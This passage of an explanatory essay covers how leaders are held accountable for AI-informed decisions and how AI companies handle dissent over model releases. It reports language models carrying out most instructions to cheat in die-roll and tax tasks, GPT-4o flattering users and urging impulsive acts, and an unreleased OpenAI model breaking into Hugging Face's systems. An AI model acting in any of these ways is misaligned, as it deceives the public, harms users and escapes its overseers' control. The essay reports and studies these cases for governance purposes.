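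The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people made judgments from several clues. In the simpler tasks, where each clue added a fixed amount to the answer, people held accountable for their process made consistently better judgments than those held accountable for outcomes. The advantage disappeared in the complex tasks, where the effect of one clue depended on the others. De Langhe and colleagues think that process accountability helps people work out how much each clue matters, but doesn't improve judgments based on resemblance to past cases. An acquisition is probably closer to the complex tasks, since a strong sales team adds little value if the two companies' products don't fit.

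Having to justify how they reach a judgment may not make people more accurate, even in simple tasks. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, had 254 people estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. Some had to explain 20 of their 250 training judgments well enough for another person to reproduce them, without knowing in advance which ones. This didn't change their accuracy in either the simple or the complex version of the task. It only made them less confident in the judgments they had to explain.

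*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combines nine experiments with 1,080 participants. Overall, outcome and process accountability did equally well. Outcome accountability was better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments with complex tasks, and process accountability was better by 0.96 in the three with simple tasks. Results varied widely within each group of experiments. A single forecasting tournament supplied 422 of the participants, so the finding on complex tasks depends partly on that tournament.

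Patil and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the older laboratory results. First, participants usually didn't know what the researchers considered a good process, so the safest response was to think broadly, whereas a manager with an official checklist can simply complete it. Second, participants under process accountability often expected an interview about their reasoning, while those under outcome accountability might only get a bonus for accuracy. Expecting an interview may have made the first group feel more respected, which could have improved their work.

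### A ten-month forecasting tournament

In the experiment closest to an executive's situation, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 people to answer for their accuracy, their process or both equally. All received the same training. From August 2014 to June 2015, they could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and update their forecasts at any time.

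Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of how useful each person's written reasons were. The table uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so 0.277 would be about 0.14 on the scale in the ten-forecast example.

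| Forecasters answered for | Score of the group's average forecast | Written reasons that led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

People held accountable only for accuracy forecast best, and their lead over those held accountable only for process grew during the season. When the researchers compared individuals instead of group averages, people held accountable for both accuracy and process did about as well as those held accountable only for accuracy. They also wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers who changed their forecasts became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group wrote the explanation. For a company that wants good decisions and useful objections, holding leaders accountable for both accuracy and process looks like the best compromise.

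The process group's result is a reason to be wary of checklists. Forecasters who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate in all three groups, yet the process group, which had the most reason to use them, did worst. Its members probably weren't gaming their score, because Chang and colleagues never told them exactly which habits counted. The habits that good forecasters share may not help much when people make those habits their goal.

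Another group, the control, was not held accountable for anything and scored 0.411, far worse than a comparable group held accountable for accuracy. That comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't assign people to the control group at random and gave them no training or feedback. A separate test suggested that the lack of training made little difference.

Tournament forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month, on questions with clear answers. A chief executive may wait three years to learn whether an acquisition worked, and even then people will disagree about it. The results therefore apply best to repeated decisions, such as setting prices, stock levels and sales targets.

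### Accountability when the advice comes from a machine

Automation bias can persist even when people distrust the machine. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a flight-simulation experiment in which students had a computer aid that was sometimes wrong and instruments that they knew were always right. The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. They thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy can't explain their mistakes.

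Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that accountability could reduce automation bias. Students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance checked the automated aid more and made fewer errors. But *Automation bias*, a simulator study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation, but they may simply have been more careful people.

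An experiment with a hiring dashboard also found no benefit from telling people they were accountable. For *Check the box!* (2023), researchers asked 93 people, mostly students, to pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, whose academic title it hadn't recognised. One group read that they were legally obliged to verify the dashboard's assessments, were responsible for the choice and would have to explain their reasoning. This group checked the assessments no more than the control group did and chose no better.

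Another group was warned that such systems make errors. In the first task, its members opened an average of about 15 detailed pages, compared with eight in the control group. They didn't choose more of the right applicants, but they rated their own decisions more highly. An executive who has clicked through all the supporting evidence may also feel reassured without having found the mistake.

The dashboard experiment divided 93 people among six versions, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Participants in any experiment may also feel watched already, so an instruction would make less difference. Still, a policy sentence saying the executive "remains accountable" probably won't make anyone check a forecast. Executives have more reason to check if they know somebody will compare the forecast with the result on a fixed date and ask them about the difference.

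### Giving a machine only a goal

Holding leaders to account only for results is riskier when they can hand work to AI agents. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how people instruct a machine that can cheat for them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each reported 1, two cents for each 2 and so on. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others told a simple program how to report them. The researchers ran the experiment with 597 people, then with another 801 who could choose whether to delegate.

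| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were honest or asked for honesty |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a machine, following the participant's rule for each number | About 75% |
| By a machine, using example data the participant chose | About 50% |
| By a machine, with only a goal set on a dial | 12% to 16% |

The dial ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". People who turned it towards profit never had to tell the machine to lie, and Köbis and colleagues think this made cheating feel more acceptable. The design may exaggerate the effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, compared with one of the three sets of example data. Moving the dial one notch from the honest setting counted as partial cheating. But outright cheating also became more common when people could give vaguer instructions.

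In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. In the die-roll task, they asked for dishonesty about a quarter of the time, and no more often from a machine than from a person. But human agents carried out only roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while four language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in a similar task about declaring income for tax. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

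Reporting die rolls is very different from running a company, and participants could earn at most 60 cents from ten rolls. For leaders judged on results alone, the closest equivalent to the dial is an instruction such as "raise the margin by five points this quarter". A human sales manager might refuse to mislead customers to meet that goal. A leader who gives it to an AI agent instead doesn't have to ask whether the agent misled them, and has a financial reason not to.

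A board can reduce this risk by keeping the leader's instructions to the agent and reading a sample of them. The leader should also state in those instructions what the agent must not do. In the die-roll and tax experiments, explicitly forbidding false reports at the end of the user's instructions worked best. General reminders about honesty had much less effect on most of the models. If a leader sets a target without limits and the agent breaks the law to reach it, the leader should answer for that even if profits rose.

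### What directors and senior managers must show

The law mostly protects leaders who follow a reasonable process. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, the business judgment rule presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Shareholders who can't rebut that presumption will normally lose, however badly the decision turned out. The rule doesn't protect directors who had a personal stake in the decision, and it doesn't excuse a breach of contract, which was the problem at Krafton.

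A good price may not protect directors who approve a sale without informing themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a rail-car leasing company, grossly negligent for approving its sale at a two-hour meeting. The offer was well above the market price, but the directors had relied on a short oral presentation and had no written valuation. A year later, Delaware began allowing companies to exempt directors from damages for this kind of carelessness, and in 2022 it allowed a narrower exemption for some senior officers. Many leaders therefore have little reason to fear personal liability for a badly prepared decision made in good faith.

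Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. They can rely on outside experts too, if the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts' competence. The statute refers to a "person", so a chatbot's answer probably wouldn't qualify on its own. It is safer for a director to rely on a named analyst who ran the system, checked its output and is prepared to defend it. The provision is written for directors, so an executive who doesn't sit on the board can't count on it.

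These rules make sense for courts, since judges can't easily tell whether a merger failed because it was a bad idea or because of bad luck. But the rules also reward a well-documented process, and Trans Union's directors could now get a written valuation from an AI system in minutes, whether or not any of them read it critically.

The UK's senior managers regime is stricter about naming who is responsible. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulator can't penalise a manager for a loss alone, but it can if the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in that manager's area and the manager didn't take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

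In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer of TSB when the bank's move to a new computer system went badly wrong in 2018. The regulator found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main supplier properly, such as testing the supplier's assurances that it was ready. An executive who accepts an AI vendor's accuracy figures without asking how the vendor measured them could face similar criticism.

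The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's other main financial regulator, said in April 2024 that the regime already applies to firms' use of AI, and in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers should have about the AI systems they answer for. Such guidance would clarify what counts as a reasonable step, but boards would still have to hold managers to account for ordinary bad forecasts themselves.

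### A rule that combines process and results

Tetlock and Mellers describe a system in finance that judges traders on both their results and the risks they take. Traders can earn a lot by being right, but the firm limits how much risk they can take with its money. A trader who breaks the limits can be fired even after making a large profit. A board can treat AI-informed decisions similarly by setting the measures of success in advance, reviewing the result on a set date and keeping a record of dissent.

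At the oven company, the COO would write down what counts as success on the day of the decision to close Eastfield. The COO might put a 75% chance on orders from March to May staying below what the other two factories can supply, and predict savings of at least €170,000 a week by the end of the year. The sales director puts the same chance at 45%. If orders stay below that level, the COO scores about 0.06 and the sales director scores 0.30. If they don't, the COO scores 0.56 and the sales director scores 0.20. A single result is little evidence of how well either of them forecasts, so the company adds it to the record of their other forecasts.

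The COO would also set a minimum, such as €100,000 a week. If the plan fell below it, somebody else would decide whether to continue. Simonson and Staw's work supports setting the minimum in advance, and giving the decision to another person addresses the temptation to defend a failing plan. The COO would have to explain a miss in writing, much as the Bank of England's governor does when inflation is too far from its target. Anyone who later changes a measure should record the date and the reason and keep the original on file.

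The board should assess the process before it knows the result. In February, the chair of the audit committee can record whether the COO had the forecast checked and dealt with the sales director's objection. If the chair waited until the following year, knowing the result would make a weak process look wise or a reasonable one look foolish. Once the result is known, the board can combine its assessments of the process and the result.

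| Process, assessed at the time | Result met the target | Result missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence checked and objections answered | Full credit | No penalty for one miss; look for a pattern |
| Serious objection ignored | Reduced credit, despite the profit | Leader answers for both |

The balance between process and results should depend on how many comparable results there are. An executive who sets hundreds of prices a year with an AI system produces enough evidence for the board to judge mostly on results. Process has to count for more when an executive closes one factory in a career. The 50:50 split in the forecasting tournament was a starting point, and Chang and colleagues suggest adjusting it to the task and to how reliably a good process leads to good results.

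Dissenters should face the same review, with some protection. If orders stay low, the sales director's estimate will look too pessimistic, but she shouldn't lose pay for one well-argued objection that proved wrong. Her record over time matters more. If her estimates are repeatedly better than the COO's, the board has reason to ask why the COO keeps overruling her, even when profits are good.

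## How AI companies handle dissent over their own releases

AI companies face a version of the oven company's problem several times a year, when they decide whether a new model is ready for the public. The chief executive can't test everything, so the decision depends on a file of results. AI systems now produce much of that file and also help build the model under review.

### Why a release is an AI-informed decision

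Before a release, developers test the new model on large sets of questions and tasks and score its answers automatically, often with another model. An executive reading those scores is in much the same position as one reading a sales forecast.

AI also does a growing share of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed that the public track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. On the first measure, Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude "leads" about a quarter of the work, meaning it does most of a task while people supervise.

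IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. To measure this, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. An executive who uses the 26% figure to decide how fast to proceed is therefore relying on Claude models to assess Claude's role.

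People also see little of what Anthropic's agents do. The company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Anyone who doubts how the system picks those 50 would need to read some of the other flagged transcripts to check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays from coding agents for every workday of their own. But people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" a system, and high-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output. Release decisions are therefore AI-informed rather than automated, provided the people making them can still examine the evidence.

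The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude's review can't count as independent challenge because the assessment is about Claude models, though Claude may well find a flaw in the argument.

### Testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to release the update.

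OpenAI had changed several parts of the model's training, including adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI's model did well on most automated evaluations, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares versions on a small group of real users. Experienced staff also talk to each new model at length, a practice OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, a risk staff had discussed for a while, and no pre-release test measured it.

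OpenAI then chose to trust the numbers over the testers' unease and launched the update. By Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI now says launching was "the wrong call".

The software developer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests "overrule" the testers' "vibe checks" (Willison, 2025). The A/B test was particularly weak evidence because it measured whether users liked the answers, as did the ratings that had helped to cause the problem. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model would do well on both, and only the testers were using a different standard.

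Still, testers saying that the model "felt slightly off" is weak evidence. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, and it doesn't say in its account how often testers had been uneasy about an update that turned out fine. Their remarks were comments, the weakest grade of objection, and nobody was required to turn them into a measurable test. A hold of a few days, long enough to write and run a test for flattery, would probably have been better than a veto.

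The launch may have looked easier to undo than it was. OpenAI restored the old model within a week, but that did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for some releases and said it would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. These changes widen the grounds for stopping a release, but in its account OpenAI doesn't name anyone who can stop one on those grounds, so testers with concerns still depend on leaders being willing to listen.

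### Who can stop a release

OpenAI has a more formal procedure for the most severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group reviews reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, then advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

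OpenAI's safety committee has formal power over releases. Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, reported in 2024 that it could delay a launch over safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general got the company to agree that the committee could halt a release even if the model met OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that the company had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups. Spreading the work might bring safety staff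 closer to the people building the models, but it could also leave the Safety Advisory Group without a team whose main job is to look for reasons against a release.

After the breach, OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it also paused its largest planned training run of that type. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened restrictions on a model called Astra because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, Astra-class models' computing power fell by 59.2% in the training OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A hold on one model can therefore leave the overall pace of research much the same, so whoever orders a hold should specify what it covers.

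Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) jointly approve a Risk Report every three to six months and make the final decision on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. Its procedures include no rule for a disagreement between the two. The RSO appears to have a veto, because the relevant decisions need the RSO's approval, but using it against their own chief executive would take considerable courage.

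Anthropic staff comment on the draft report, and their comments go to the chief executive and the RSO. After both approve the report, the comments also go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. A similar rule at Krafton would have sent Maria Park's warning to the directors automatically, though perhaps too late, because Anthropic's directors normally receive the comments after the decision.

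The directors and the Trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar dangers. A veto makes sense here because any company in a race can use that argument, and its executives have an incentive to believe it.

Google DeepMind has published less about who decides on releases. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reached a dangerous level of ability could go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" accepted the case that it was safe. The framework gave some internal councils as examples but did not specify who could overrule them. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use.

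| Grade | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, 2025 frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Expert testers and other staff | Staff feedback on the Risk Report, which the board also receives | Not described |
| Recorded objection | Safety Advisory Group's advice, which leadership can reject | Outside reviewer's published disagreement; no duty to reply | Not described |
| Escalation | Complaint under a staff concerns policy | Breach report to a choice of recipients; quarterly summary to the board | Not described |
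| Hold | Board's safety committee | No separate holder | Possible, but no named holder |
| Veto | Board's safety committee | RSO, in principle; board and Trust when the case depends on rivals' risks | Internal body, for dangerous abilities |

None of these documents gives an ordinary employee the right to a written answer from the person who made the decision. Most companies could add this right with little effort, and it would have been appropriate for the GPT-4o testers.

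### How staff can report a breach

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The options include at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and must include a director if the complaint is about the RSO. The company promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that poses a serious safety risk. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report and could notice if the public version left out something important.

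OpenAI lets staff raise concerns anonymously. Until 2024, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after press reports that May. Anthropic's policy now states that agreements of this kind may not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the agreement exists.

These channels are for reporting breaches of the rules. An employee who thinks the company followed its policy and still made a terrible decision has nothing to report through them. Legal protection has the same gap.

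California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against staff who report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Staff must reasonably believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and report to directors and officers every quarter.

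SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 would probably not have protected the GPT-4o testers, because a chatbot's flattery falls far short of the act's definition of catastrophe.

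Existing federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, but a reckless release may not involve fraud. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, proposed extending protection to contractors and to reports of security flaws and dangers to public safety, even where no law had been broken.

### Evaluators inside the company

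In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

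METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. When a committee of British MPs asked for the full report, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, refused because the information could help other developers speed up. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

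In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but publicly disagreed with its host by calling it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it gave a central estimate of just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

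The figure's closeness to two matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the rate of AI progress, if automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause. Once that threshold is crossed, any heavily redacted report must have outside review. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, although the Trust can also ask for a review and must approve the choice of reviewer. In this case, Anthropic had invited METR anyway.

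METR published its review on 5 November, about 16 weeks after the date in question, which would be too late for a hold. Anthropic's policy sets a 30-day target for compulsory reviews and also aims to finish them before the board sees the report.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no before METR had published either document. Gyges worried that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, that the team is small, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against the first worry, but the other two remain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR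 use its models for free.

Evaluators won't be able to work for free for every large developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years, and acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture makes money by helping companies adopt AI, so it has more to lose from a harsh report than a nonprofit does. The experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat supports having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators.

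Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require some of this. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: evaluators inside AI companies, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A legal right of entry would answer SE Gyges's point about withdrawn access. Lawmakers would still have to decide who pays the evaluators, what companies may redact, and whether an evaluator can delay a release or only write about it afterwards. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

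### The case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that these companies should have internal auditors who report to the board, as in the third line of the "three lines" risk management model used by banks. Schuett thinks this would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and whistleblowers someone to approach.

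Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows where an auditor would help, because one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, carries out the policy, approves decisions under it, interprets it and receives complaints that someone has broken it. A bank would normally divide those jobs between at least two departments. Anthropic commissions an outside check about once a year, but the check covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it judged its models correctly.

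Schuett also notes that audit slows work down, that managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on finding people who can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is severe because even AI developers are unsure how to measure the risks. An auditor could still have asked OpenAI in April 2025 which test would detect what the testers were worried about.

### Dissent that went outside

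On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 staff of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Appealing to the government makes sense if the signatories thought that no company would slow down alone. Internal channels are of little use for that objection, since even a sympathetic chief executive can't bind competitors.

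Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

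A resignation gets attention because the person gives something up, but the company also loses a critic. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff in October to leave the leading AI companies. If many did, feedback on the next Risk Report would come mainly from people who were comfortable with the risks. If they all stayed, leaders could point to their presence as a sign that the company was careful. Which choice is better for a particular person probably depends on whether their objections have ever changed anything.

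The companies have moved in the direction the letter asked for. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety measures caught up. It is hard to know how much credit the dissenters deserve, because Amodei had his own reasons for wanting a slowdown and the hacking incidents had caused widespread alarm.

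Companies may also fail to follow through on public concessions. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 cases in which people challenged those responsible for AI systems, including employee protests at Google over military and government contracts. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so the sample can't show how often such challenges succeed. But the successes they found were often partial or reversible, and some institutions made concessions to buy time. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat carrying out a promise as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. For Anthropic's staff, that would mean finding out who can end the pause, and on what evidence.
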